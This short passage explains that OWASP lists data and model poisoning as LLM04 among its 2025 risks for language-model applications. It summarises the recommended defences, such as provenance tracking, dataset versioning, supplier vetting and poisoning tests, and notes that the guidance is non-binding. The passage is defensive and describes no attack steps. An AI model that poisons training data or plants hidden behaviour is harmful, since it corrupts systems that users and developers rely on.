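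OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, includes data and model poisoning as LLM04 in its 2025 list of ten major risks for language-model applications. It recommends tracking where data came from, keeping versions of datasets, vetting suppliers and testing for signs of poisoning. It also advises developers to store information from users in a searchable database, where they can correct it without retraining the model. Like NIST's guidance, these recommendations have no legal force of their own, though a customer can make them binding in a contract.
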